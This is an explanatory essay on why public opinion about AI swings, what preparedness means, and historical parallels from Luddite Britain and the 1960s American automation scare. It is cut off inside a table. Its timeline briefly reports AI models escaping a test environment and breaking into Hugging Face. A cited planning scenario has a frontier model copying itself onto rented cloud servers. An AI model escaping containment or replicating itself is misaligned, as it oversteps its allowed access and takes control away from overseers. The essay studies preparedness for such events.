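# Why public debate about AI swings between optimism and alarm, and what the swings do to preparedness

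## What it means for debate to swing and for a society to be prepared

Public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) has changed direction several times since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The prevailing tone among prominent commentators went from excitement to alarm in 2023, to talk of an investment bubble in 2025, and back to alarm in 2026, while the measured abilities of AI systems kept rising. Debate about factory machinery in nineteenth-century Britain, automation in the United States of the 1960s, and nuclear power went through similar reversals. The reversals matter because governments and companies base their decisions about preparing for a technology's effects partly on what influential people say about it.

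Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, is a recent example. In his January annual letter, Gates (2026) called himself "still an optimist" and gave AI as the reason. *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (Fried, 2026) reports that by August he saw "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) quotes an essay in which he also complained about the lack of preparation: "There is no plan to ease the entry into the AI era."

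### What can swing

A swing is a reversal, within months or a few years, in the prevailing judgement of a technology's effects. For example, the same newspapers might praise AI in spring and warn of its dangers the following winter. A steady change in one direction is a trend, however large it becomes, as when people grow slightly more worried about AI every year for a decade.

The "prevailing" judgement could be that of elites or of the general public. Elite opinion means the published views of politicians, executives, investors, researchers and commentators. Researchers measure public opinion through polls. The two can move at different times or in different directions.

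Valence is whether people judge something good or bad. *VET* (Morris, 2026) separates it from beliefs about how effective AI is and how fast its abilities, adoption and impact will advance. In this scheme, people who hold "AI Hype" and "AI Doom" views both believe AI is powerful and improving quickly, but they disagree about whether the result will be good. Someone can therefore move from one view to the other by changing a single belief. Talk of a bubble is different because it usually expresses doubt about how well AI works or how soon it will become profitable, and a person can hold that doubt while thinking AI good, bad or neither.

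Salience is how much attention people give an issue, whatever they think of it. In a classic study of the 1968 US presidential election, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw compared the issues in the news with those that a hundred residents of Chapel Hill, North Carolina, considered most important. The two lists matched closely. Heavy coverage can make an issue feel urgent without changing anyone's opinion of it.

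When a columnist writes that the debate has swung, the public may have become more optimistic or more alarmed about AI, it may be paying the issue more or less attention, or editors and politicians may be hearing from different members of the elite than before. An invented example shows how much these can differ.

Suppose that 100 people write regularly about AI. Sixty expect it to do more good than harm, and forty expect the reverse. In January a company launches an impressive product. Each hopeful writer publishes two articles that month and each worried writer publishes one, so 120 of the 160 articles, or 75 per cent, are hopeful. In June an AI system causes an accident. Each hopeful writer now publishes one article and each worried writer publishes four, so only 60 of the 220 articles, or 27 per cent, are hopeful. Salience has risen, because the writers published more articles in total,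 but a survey would find sixty of them hopeful and forty worried in both months. A minister who read only the headlines would badly overestimate how many writers had changed their minds. The minister could correct this by following the same named writers over time, but not by counting more headlines.

### What it takes to be prepared

Preparedness means having, before an effect arrives, the expertise, information, legal powers, plans and money to deal with it. Disaster managers use the word in much the same way. The definition in *Preparedness* (2017), from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), requires plans to be backed by formal institutional, legal and budgetary capacities. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They argue that well before a model becomes dangerous, a state needs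 to know who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise.

Outsiders can look for evidence of all five parts, though it is harder to see in a company than in a government. In the table, a frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, and a safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models and for what it will do if they prove dangerous.

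| Part | What to look for in a government | What to look for in a company |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Staff who can test a frontier model themselves | Safety testers with enough standing to delay a release |
| Information | A duty on developers to report incidents, and an office that reads the reports | Test results from before release, and records of failures after it |
| Legal powers | A statute that lets a named agency demand data or order a shutdown | Written authority for a named person to halt training or withdraw a model |
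| Plans | A response plan with a lead agency, and exercises that rehearse it | A safety framework with thresholds and a stated action for each |
| Money | A budget line that outlasts the current year | Staff time and computing power set aside for safety work |

Mengesha and colleagues apply such a list to a scenario in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. If that happened today, who would detect it? Which agency would be responsible, whom would it have to consult, and could it legally compel the cloud provider to cut the model off? We can answer these questions without knowing how likely the event is, so they are useful when experts disagree about the future as widely as they do about AI.

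A document by itself is weak evidence of preparedness. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for transmission by people without symptoms, the defining feature of COVID-19. Governments can also receive information without a way to decide how to act on it. California's Senate Bill 53 gives large AI developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for safety incidents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). But *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when a reported incident calls for international coordination.

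Having only some of the necessary capabilities may help very little. In a pilot exercise, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities, out of a list of 65, against a range of crisis scenarios. They judged that a competent government could improvise only one of the 13 in time. In some scenarios where humans lose control of an AI system, they judged that 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so lacking any one of them would defeat the response. Biological and cyber attacks looked more manageable because existing institutions cover part of the work. The research team assigned the ratings itself, with at most two for each capability, and treats the ranking as tentative. The exercise is better read as careful reasoning about what depends on what than as a measurement of any state's preparedness. Its results broadly agree with another assessment, however. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for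 Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a 2025 judgement by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that governments were underprepared for a major AI incident in the following one to three years.

### Slow laws, sudden events and short openings

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. Larry Downes's much-quoted version, from his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption*, is that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology policy blog, discusses this alongside an older dilemma from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a young technology but cannot foresee its harms, and once the harms are plain, too much depends on the technology to change it easily. The European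 Union's AI Act seems a textbook case of the pacing problem. The European Commission proposed it in 2021 with general-purpose AI outside its scope, ChatGPT appeared the next year, and legislators had to rework the text before they adopted it in June 2024. Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm reject that reading in The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* (2023). They argue that governments had been funding AI and writing strategies to spread it since at least 2017, and that lobbying by large technology companies helped keep general-purpose systems out of the first draft. Even so, the gap can be real, because a government can subsidise a technology and still employ nobody able to inspect it. But each delay needs its own explanation, since officials may have been unable to act sooner or may have preferred not to.

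Swings make slow lawmaking harder, since a bill that takes three years can be introduced in one public mood and reach its final vote in another. Sudden events can speed lawmaking up. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis, disaster or other shock that pushes a problem onto the political agenda, and Thomas Birkland narrowed it in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Birkland's version must be sudden and fairly rare, must do or threaten harm to a definable place or community, and must become known to policymakers and the public at almost the same moment. The Exxon Valdez oil spill fits this definition, and it broke a long deadlock in Congress, leading to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. COVID-19 does not fit well, because it built up over weeks and experts had expected something like it. Attention also doesn't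 guarantee action. School shootings in the United States dominate the agenda but seldom change the law, and single events often achieve less than an accumulation of them. The distinction between sudden and gradual harms matters for AI because it could cause both. A break-in by an AI system is a sudden event, while a slow decline in hiring shows up only in a series of statistics, with no single day when everyone notices it.

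Kingdon also introduced the idea of a policy window, a short period in which a previously stuck proposal can pass. He described three separate streams: problems competing for attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning who holds office and what they take the national mood to be. A window opens when the three can join, and "policy entrepreneurs", people who invest time and money in a cause, try to join them. The proposal has to exist beforehand, since attention tends to move on before anyone can design one. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) base their advice for AI on this idea in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. They want governments to draft treaty texts now and to give AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis, and they point to the rules that followed Chernobyl and the financial crisis of 2007–08. These examples make the theory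 look stronger because both crises did produce rules, but they also discuss the disjointed response to COVID-19 and concede that crises do not reliably produce good governance. A review of more than 300 articles found that researchers used Kingdon's terms without sharing definitions, according to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Evidence that a window was open also has to come from before the vote, because a window inferred only from a law's passing cannot explain why the law passed.

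### Timeline, November 2022 to December 2026

- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing AI beyond OpenAI's GPT-4 model. It gathered some 30,000 signatures.
- May 2023: Heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
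- November 2023: Britain hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park.
- June 2024: The European Union adopted its AI Act.
- February 2025: France hosted a successor to the Bletchley summit under the name AI Action Summit.
- July 2025: The White House published its AI Action Plan, which favoured shielding the industry from hard regulation.
- Second half of 2025: Talk of an AI investment bubble spread.
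- September 2025: California's governor signed Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.
- December 2025: President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027.
- February 2026: The AI developer Anthropic revised its safety framework, making any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals.
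- July 2026: OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the same month an amendment postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).
- August 2026: Gates published his warning.
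- November 2026: California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, the Los Angeles Times reported in "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards" (November 2026).
- December 2026: A ban on AI "nudification" apps, which the July amendment had added to the EU's AI Act, began to apply.

### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to machine-breaking in 1811 and a chatbot in 2022, although the two have little in common on the surface.

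1. Who changed their view? Only dated statements by the same person, before and after, can settle this. Even then the record may be untidy. Morris lists Gates among the signers of the 2023 extinction statement, while Fortune (2023) reported in July of that year that he was dismissing fears of AI destroying humanity.
2. On what evidence? What matters is what the person cited and whether it was new. Gates named the coding tool Claude Code, whose abilities shocked him, and danger signs that he said the industry had once promised to heed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026).
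3. What was ready when it mattered? This is a question about the five parts of preparedness on a particular date, before anyone had time to improvise.
4. What did governments and companies build in response? Offices, powers and budgets count. Announcements count only if something followed.
5. What lasted? An institution passes if it still had its staff, its powers and its money after attention had moved elsewhere.

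## Britain and the new machinery, 1811 to 1847

In March 1811 framework knitters in the Nottinghamshire village of Arnold smashed dozens of stocking frames. They claimed to follow a "Ned Ludd", who probably never existed, and people soon called them Luddites. Knitters had made their living on such frames for generations. They objected to hosiers who used untrained workers to make cheap, shoddy stockings and then paid everyone less. In 1812 the attacks spread to machines that did replace people. Yorkshire wool finishers destroyed shearing frames, and Lancashire crowds attacked mills that used power looms.

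The government sent some 12,000 soldiers to the disturbed counties. Lord Byron used his first speech in the House of Lords to describe the knitters' poverty and oppose a bill that made frame-breaking punishable by death, but Parliament passed it in March 1812. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged seventeen men for Luddite crimes, three of them for murdering a mill owner.

Workers had also tried to use the law. The Statute of Artificers of 1563 let magistrates set wages and required a seven-year apprenticeship in many trades, and several groups of workers petitioned Parliament to enforce it. Parliament had already repealed most of the old rules on woollen manufacture in 1809, and it repealed the statute's wage clauses in 1813 and its apprenticeship clauses in 1814.

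### Ricardo's reversal

David Ricardo, a retired stockbroker and Britain's leading economist, entered Parliament in 1819 believing that machinery was good for workers. He reasoned that a stocking manufacturer who bought a machine and dismissed some workers would still have the capital that used to pay them. To earn a profit on it, the manufacturer would hire people to make something else, and people would buy these new goods because their desire for comforts had no obvious limit. Wages would therefore hold steady while prices fell, so workers could buy more.

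Ricardo withdrew this argument in a new chapter for the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, published in 1821. He distinguished a country's net produce, which landlords and capitalists receive as rent and profit, from its gross produce, which also includes what workers live on. He had assumed that the two always rose together, but now thought that a machine could keep profits up while gross produce shrank.

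Ricardo's example is an employer with £20,000 of capital, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. In an ordinary year the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which covers the wages and leaves a profit of £2,000. Then the employer has half the workers spend a year building a machine. To convert these sums into numbers of workers, suppose each worker earns £25 a year.

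| | Ordinary year | Year of building the machine | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Value of new machine | none | £7,500 | none |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Workers employed | 520 | 520 | 220 |

In Ricardo's example, nobody loses a job while the machine is being built. At the end of that year, though, the employer has only £7,500 worth of necessities, because half the work went into the machine. After taking the usual £2,000 profit, the employer has £5,500 left for wages and must dismiss 300 people, even though their capital is still worth £20,000. Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machinery often hurt them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

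The result depends on total output falling. If the machine were productive enough to supply as many necessities as before, the employer could keep everyone on. Ricardo also expected cheaper goods to help capitalists save more and eventually hire again. He thought inventions spread gradually in practice, and that discouraging them would drive a country's capital abroad and lose it even more jobs. He had changed his view of who might lose from machinery, but he still advised governments to allow it.

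His reason for changing his mind is less certain. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think the distress of the hand-loom weavers probably influenced him. The weavers' protests peaked in 1818–19, and Ricardo sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief. He had also rejected a similar argument from the writer John Barton in 1817, which suggests that theory alone had not persuaded him. The Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), a summary of their paper, presents this likely motive as fact.

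The dates only weakly support a link between the protests and Ricardo's change of mind. According to Sraffa's *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy* (1951), Ricardo apparently still held his old view on 29 November 1820, more than a year after the protests peaked, and had abandoned it by 12 March 1821. In the autumn of 1820 he was writing notes on a rival textbook by Thomas Malthus, and some of them come close to the new argument. An acquaintance also wrote in his diary that his own objection, raised at Ricardo's dinner table, led to the chapter. The chapter contains no evidence about weavers' wages. The weavers' suffering may have made Ricardo more willing to reconsider, but the surviving evidence points at least as much to debate among economists.

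Ricardo's follower J. R. McCulloch moved in the opposite direction. In January 1820 he wrote in the Edinburgh Review that machinery at first lowers wages. Ricardo wrote to him to disagree, and in March 1821 McCulloch wrote in the same journal that no improvement in machinery could lower wages. Ricardo's new chapter appalled him, and that June he wrote to Ricardo that if the chapter was right, the laws against the Luddites were a disgrace.

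Two prominent economists had swapped sides, so the balance of opinion between them did not change. By 1830, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, Senior was treating Ricardo's example as one of only two exceptions to the rule that machinery does not lower the general level of wages. Maneschi describes the wider public as ambivalent, marvelling at machines while many workers feared them. This looks more like a lasting division of opinion than a swing.

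### What happened to the weavers

Machines had at first made the hand-loom weavers prosperous. Allen (2016) explains in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that spinning factories produced so much cheap yarn from the 1780s that demand for weavers soared. The weavers' high pay then made it worthwhile to develop a power loom, even a slow one.

Acemoglu and Johnson report that hand-loom weavers' weekly pay fell from 240 old pence (£1) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Cotton factory workers earned about 120 pence in both 1806 and 1820. The weavers' purchasing power fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. An 1835 parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings could buy 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–25, averaging across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Weavers petitioning for help had a reason to exaggerate, but witnesses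 with little sympathy for them also described the decline.

The power loom probably explains less of the fall in hand weavers' pay before 1820 than popular accounts suggest. In 1820 Britain had 14,150 power looms and about 240,000 hand-loom weavers. On Allen's estimates, the best power looms of the time worked at about the speed of a good hand weaver, although mills ran them for longer hours. Together they could have done the work of perhaps 25,000 hand weavers, or roughly a tenth of the trade. The number of hand weavers had grown by 56,000 since 1806 because the work was easy to learn. That competition would have lowered pay even without a new machine. Power looms mattered much more later, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 of them.

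At least 200,000 people were still weaving by hand in the early 1830s. Some preferred independence to factory discipline, but Lancashire also had little other work, and the mills hired mainly women and children.

Historians have argued since the 1950s about whether workers elsewhere gained enough to make up for this, in a debate that Allen (2017) calls acrimonious. He says that most now accept Charles Feinstein's index of real wages, meaning wages adjusted for prices. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, Feinstein's figures show a rise of 21 per cent between 1770 and 1833, while a more optimistic series by Gregory Clark shows 40 per cent. Neither shows much growth until well into the 1810s, and historians widely agree that steady growth began only in the mid or late 1830s, when a weaver who was 25 in 1806 would have been about 55.

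### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Farm labourers in southern and eastern England earned up to half their winter income by threshing, or beating grain from the husks. Threshing machines took much of that work away. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began the "Captain Swing" riots, named after the signature on threatening letters to farmers. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, including attacks on 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted.

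In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines helped cause the unrest. They searched 60 regional newspapers and a set of farm surveys for mentions of the machines and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1 per cent of the parishes where they found a machine and 13.6 per cent of the others.

That comparison alone could mislead, since farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked at soil, which affected where farmers used machines but had nothing to do with the labourers' mood. Early machines threshed only wheat profitably, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830–32, although they had been no calmer in earlier decades. This is good evidence that the machines were a cause of the riots.

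The size of the effect is less certain. The soil method gives an estimate of about 6.4 extra riots for each recorded machine, while the simpler comparison gives fewer than 0.4. Missing records probably explain much of the gap. Of 320 parishes where crowds attacked threshing machines, only 36 had a published advertisement mentioning one, so there may have been several unrecorded machines for each recorded one.

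Machines were also more strongly linked to riots where labourers had few alternatives. The association was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby, and it was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the unrest to a wildfire, saying that someone will always throw a match but the forest has to be dry. The riots may also have slowed innovation. A 2017 version of *Rage Against the Machines* found that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the affected areas.

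### Factory inspectors and the weavers' commission

Parliament had limited children's hours in cotton mills in 1802 and 1819, but it left enforcement to local magistrates, and many mill owners ignored the rules. The Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited those under thirteen to 48 hours a week. It also created posts for four inspectors, who could enter some 3,000 mills and reported regularly to the government. Four people could not watch every mill, but the state now had its own expertise, information and legal powers. The Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day. Owners evaded the limit by working these employees in relays, so Parliament tightened the law in 1850. The inspectorate survived until 1975, when the new Health and Safety Executive absorbed it.

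None of this helped weavers who had lost their living. The parliamentary committee of 1835 supported a bill to set minimum rates of pay, but the House of Commons rejected it. A royal commission on the hand-loom weavers, with Senior as a leading member, began work in 1837 and reported in 1841. It opposed fixing wages and advised weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it.

The Swing riots had faster political effects than the weavers' decline, which lasted decades and produced mostly inquiries. The riots were sudden, violent and visible to everyone at once, like the focusing events that Birkland described. Within two years Parliament had passed the Great Reform Act, which gave more men the vote, and a royal commission was examining poor relief. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, cite evidence that voters who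 experienced the riots favoured reformers, though rivalry within the elite also helped the act to pass.

### Active and passive responses

Vickers and Ziebarth divide government responses to technological change into active ones, which are deliberate, and passive ones, which come from programmes that already exist for other reasons. The Old Poor Law of 1601 was a passive response. Parliament passed it after the disastrous harvests of 1596 and 1597, and it required every parish to tax itself to support its poor. Two centuries later it was supporting people who had lost work to machines, without any new decision by Parliament.

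They count the 1834 amendment of the Poor Law as active. The royal commission argued that parishes let employers pay less by topping up low wages. Parliament then tried to restrict relief to people who entered a workhouse, and made workhouses unpleasant enough to deter applicants.

The distinction is useful, but an active response may leave displaced workers worse off, as the frame-breaking act of 1812 and the Poor Law amendment of 1834 did. Governments can also remove passive protection just when people need it. Parliament repealed the wage and apprenticeship rules of 1563 during the Luddite years, when they might have slowed the fall in some workers' pay. It then restricted poor relief while hand-loom weaving was collapsing. It is also not always clear which label fits, since the lawmakers of 1834 worried about rural unrest and the cost of relief as well as machinery.

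Vickers and Ziebarth also claim that responses to technological change are necessarily improvised, because nobody can predict which breakthroughs will come or what they will require. This fits the early years well, since few people in the 1790s, when weavers were prospering, could have planned for their ruin. But by the 1830s the claim fits badly. Weavers' pay had been falling for a generation, and Parliament had collected volumes of evidence about it. Many of its members opposed interfering with wages on principle, and before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote. The factory inspectors were hardly an improvisation either, since Parliament created them after two earlier laws had failed for lack of enforcement.

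### The optimists' reply

Optimists can point to enormous gains. Acemoglu and Johnson report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century and about 300 hours by 1795. Clothing became cheaper, employment grew across many industries without mass unemployment, and real wages eventually rose. Ricardo's warning about capital moving abroad also gave Britain a reason to keep its machines.

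But in 2015 Joel Mokyr, a historian generally optimistic about technology, and his colleagues conceded that by many estimates wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the later gains to new kinds of work, such as railway jobs, and to wider voting rights and stronger trade unions, rather than to time alone.

The optimists' case is a strong argument against banning power looms, but it doesn't help much in deciding what Britain owed to a weaver of 45 whose trade had collapsed, because cheap cloth and higher wages mostly benefited other people. Parliament could have taxed some of those gains to support the weavers without stopping any power looms.

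## The American automation scare, 1961 to 1966

In the early 1960s many prominent Americans feared that automation, the use of computers and self-regulating machines to do work with little human help, would leave millions of people permanently unemployed. Unlike the British argument over machinery, which had lasted more than thirty years, the American one rose and faded within about five, while unemployment fell by almost half.

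| Date | Unemployment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 1959 | 5.0% | The economy was growing, ten months before a recession |
| May 1961 | 7.1% | President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for retraining |
| Early 1964 | 5.4% | A group of activists and academics sent President Johnson the Triple Revolution memorandum |
| August 1964 | About 5% | Johnson signed a law creating a commission on automation |
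| February 1966 | 3.8% | The commission published its report |

Most of these figures come from the economics blog Conversable Economist, and the one for early 1964 comes from the commission. They only partly support the idea that alarm follows unemployment, because the most radical document of the period appeared almost three years after unemployment peaked. By then the puzzle was why unemployment had stayed above 5 per cent in a growing economy.

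### Calm advice in 1955

Congress had studied automation before the scare began. In October 1955, when unemployment was a little over 4 per cent, a subcommittee under Representative Wright Patman held nine days of hearings. Witnesses described factory machines that needed little supervision and computers that processed insurance claims.

According to *Lessons From 1955* (Frazier, 2025), the subcommittee's main recommendation was to keep the economy growing so that workers who lost their jobs could find others. It also wanted better labour statistics, more retraining, and companies to take responsibility for workers harmed by the automation they introduced, and it asked unions not to defend the status quo blindly. Frazier presents the hearings as a model for AI policy today and may make them look more far-sighted than they were. Still, the commission of 1966 reached much the same main conclusion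 after five years of alarm.

### Alarm in 1961 and 1964

In February 1961, with 5.4 million people out of work, Time's *The Automation Jobless* (1961) reported that many labour experts put much of the blame on automation. One business researcher called it the country's second most important problem, after peace. The Census Bureau had needed 4,100 statisticians for its tabulations in 1950 and 50 people in 1960. The chemical industry had cut production jobs by 3 per cent since 1956 while raising output 27 per cent. A congressman worried more about the workers companies would never hire than about those they fired. But Time noted that nobody had worked out how many jobs were lost to machines and how many to the recession.

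Kennedy took up automation in May 1961, in the speech that proposed sending a man to the Moon. He asked for a four-year programme to train several hundred thousand workers, particularly in places where technology had caused lasting unemployment. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* recounts that in 1963 Life magazine photographed a machine tool called the Milwaukee-Matic surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace.

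The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) went much further. Its members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner, and the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", their word for the combination of computers and self-regulating machines. Most of the memorandum they sent to Johnson in March 1964 was about cybernation.

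"The Triple Revolution" argued in 1964 that cybernation would make output almost unlimited while needing less and less labour. But most people could buy goods only because they had jobs. If machines took the jobs, people would buy less, companies would produce less, and still more workers would lose their incomes. It argued that creating jobs could not solve this for long, so the government should guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right. It also proposed large public works during the transition, and licences to control how fast companies automated.

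As evidence, the committee cited growth in output per hour of work of more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963. It estimated that more than 8 million people wanted jobs and had none, twice the official count, which left out the many who had stopped looking. It also claimed that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957–62 through its own efforts.

That last figure is less alarming than it looks. Ben Seligman, an economist who signed the memorandum, gave a similar breakdown for 1957–63 in Commentary's *Automation and the State*. Governments directly created 46 per cent of the new jobs, government purchases 19 per cent, non-profit institutions 16 per cent, and private demand for part-time workers 14 per cent. Private demand for full-time workers created the remaining 5 per cent. These numbers show that private demand was weak, which could have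 happened with or without new machines.

The White House replied politely that Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission. Senators had introduced a bill for one in July 1963, before the memorandum, according to records of the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) hearings. *Life* (1964) called the memorandum's signers "far-out thinkers" that August.

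### How the commission explained unemployment

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress first met in January 1965. Its 14 members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson, the head of IBM. They published their report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966.

The commission first asked whether technology was advancing faster than before. Nobody could measure that directly, so the commission used productivity, meaning output per hour of work. In the private economy, productivity had grown by about 2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1947 and 3.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1965. Farming accounted for much of the difference, and without it the rate had risen only from 2 to 2.5 per cent. The commission considered this a substantial acceleration, but not a revolution.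 It also found that, in a sample of 20 major innovations, the average time from discovery to commercial use had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after 1945. Inventions that would matter by 1975 were therefore probably visible already.

The next step was arithmetic. If each worker produces more every year, the economy must sell more goods just to keep the same number of people employed. It must sell more again if the labour force is growing, though somewhat less if people work shorter hours. To hold unemployment steady, then:

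growth in output = growth in productivity + growth in the labour force − decline in hours worked

The commission expected productivity in the whole economy to grow by 2.8 per cent a year, the labour force to grow by 1.9 per cent, and working hours to fall by 0.3 or 0.4 per cent. Output would therefore have to grow by more than 4 per cent a year for unemployment to fall.

The same calculation explained why unemployment rose in the 1950s. Output grew by only 2.4 per cent a year from 1953 to 1960, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points a year would have stopped the rise. After 1960 output grew by more than 4.5 per cent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 per cent to 4.1 per cent by the end of 1965.

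The commission blamed unemployment on weak demand, but it admitted that slower productivity growth would also have kept unemployment down in the short run, so the cause could not be settled by arithmetic alone. It chose demand because governments could raise it by cutting taxes or spending more, whereas holding back productivity would make the country poorer. Its verdict was therefore partly a judgement about what governments ought to change.

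Better evidence came from the recovery after a large tax cut in 1964, when unemployment fell most among the least educated. During 1965 it fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent among people with eight years of schooling or less, and only from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent among college graduates. This counted against the structuralists, economists who thought that technology had made unskilled people unemployable, so that extra spending would not get them hired.

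The commission compared the labour market to a queue in which employers hire from the front. People with little education, and those whom employers discriminated against, stood at the back. Employers never reached them when demand was weak, but moved further down the queue as it grew. Training could move someone forward, but if the number of jobs stayed the same, somebody else moved back.

Technology did help to determine who lost their jobs, and where. The number of farmers and farmworkers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and coal mining lost 46 per cent of its jobs in the seven years to 1954. Many of these people had skills that no other local employer needed. The commission wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", meaning that there was still plenty of work, but a former miner in Appalachia might be unable to get any of it.

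Military spending on the Vietnam War was also raising demand by 1965, which complicates the test. But unemployment had already fallen from 7.1 to about 5 per cent by August 1964, before the United States sent ground combat troops. The war therefore cannot explain that fall, though it can explain some of the later one.

### A fable about horses

The economist Wassily Leontief criticized the report's reasoning on other grounds in The New York Review of Books in December 1966, using horses as an analogy for workers. America's horse population grew steadily until 1910, when it reached about 20 million, and horses had been working shorter hours for more oats. A commission of horses meeting in 1907 might have expected these trends to continue. Then people bought cars, trucks and tractors, and no amount of government spending could have saved the horses' jobs.

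Leontief argued that higher demand helps workers only while employers still need workers to meet it. If they don't, the main question is how to share income between people who own machines and people who live by their labour. He cited Ricardo's change of mind in 1821 and complained that the commission had avoided the phrase "technological unemployment", but he called its practical recommendations imaginative and comprehensive.

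The commission's view fits the evidence from the 1960s better. Bell had reported in The New York Review of Books in August 1965 that the Labor Department expected no computerisation over the next decade in 16 of the country's 36 largest industries, and that six others might use computers only in their offices. Among 1.3 million federal employees surveyed over three years, computers had displaced 1,628, and at most 2 per cent of those had lost their jobs. But this evidence is about the machines of that time. The commission limited its own forecast to ten years, and Leontief's fable is about what might happen if machines could do nearly everything.

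### Who changed their mind?

Press coverage of automation began to turn more positive about a year before the commission reported. Dissent's *Real News and Automated Villains* complained that Look, Fortune and The New York Times had published glowing stories about automation within days of each other in January 1965. But that April, Time's *The Cybernated Generation* still repeated forecasts that as little as 2 per cent of the workforce might one day have jobs.

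The best-known participants mostly kept their views. Bell called visions of unattended factories and a jobless population "silly" in 1956 and argued along the same lines in 1965. Seligman signed the memorandum in 1964 and published an equally gloomy book in 1966. Heilbroner, another signer, was still predicting in 1966 that people would run out of things to buy. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI research, replied that automation was a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems such as poverty. He took this view even though he expected machines to be able to do any human job within twenty years.

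Reuther is a partial exception. According to The American Interest, he first saw automation as more of a blessing than a curse, but he put more weight on retraining and aid to distressed towns as factory jobs disappeared. He grew more concerned, against the general trend. This evidence suggests that by 1966 editors and politicians had begun listening to different people, few of whom had changed their minds.

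### What became of the recommendations

The commission expected economic growth to help some people late or never, so it also proposed other help for them. Four of its proposals were especially relevant to workers who lost their jobs to machines.

| Proposal in 1966 | What followed |
|---|---|
| A floor under family incomes, possibly through a negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose income is below a set level | The government ran experiments from 1968. President Nixon proposed an income guarantee for families with children in 1969; the House passed it, but the Senate did not. Congress created narrower schemes instead |
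| Public jobs for people who could not find other work, starting with about 500,000 jobs at a cost of $2 billion | Congress funded a smaller programme in 1971 and later expanded it to about 750,000 jobs by 1978. It ended the jobs in the early 1980s |
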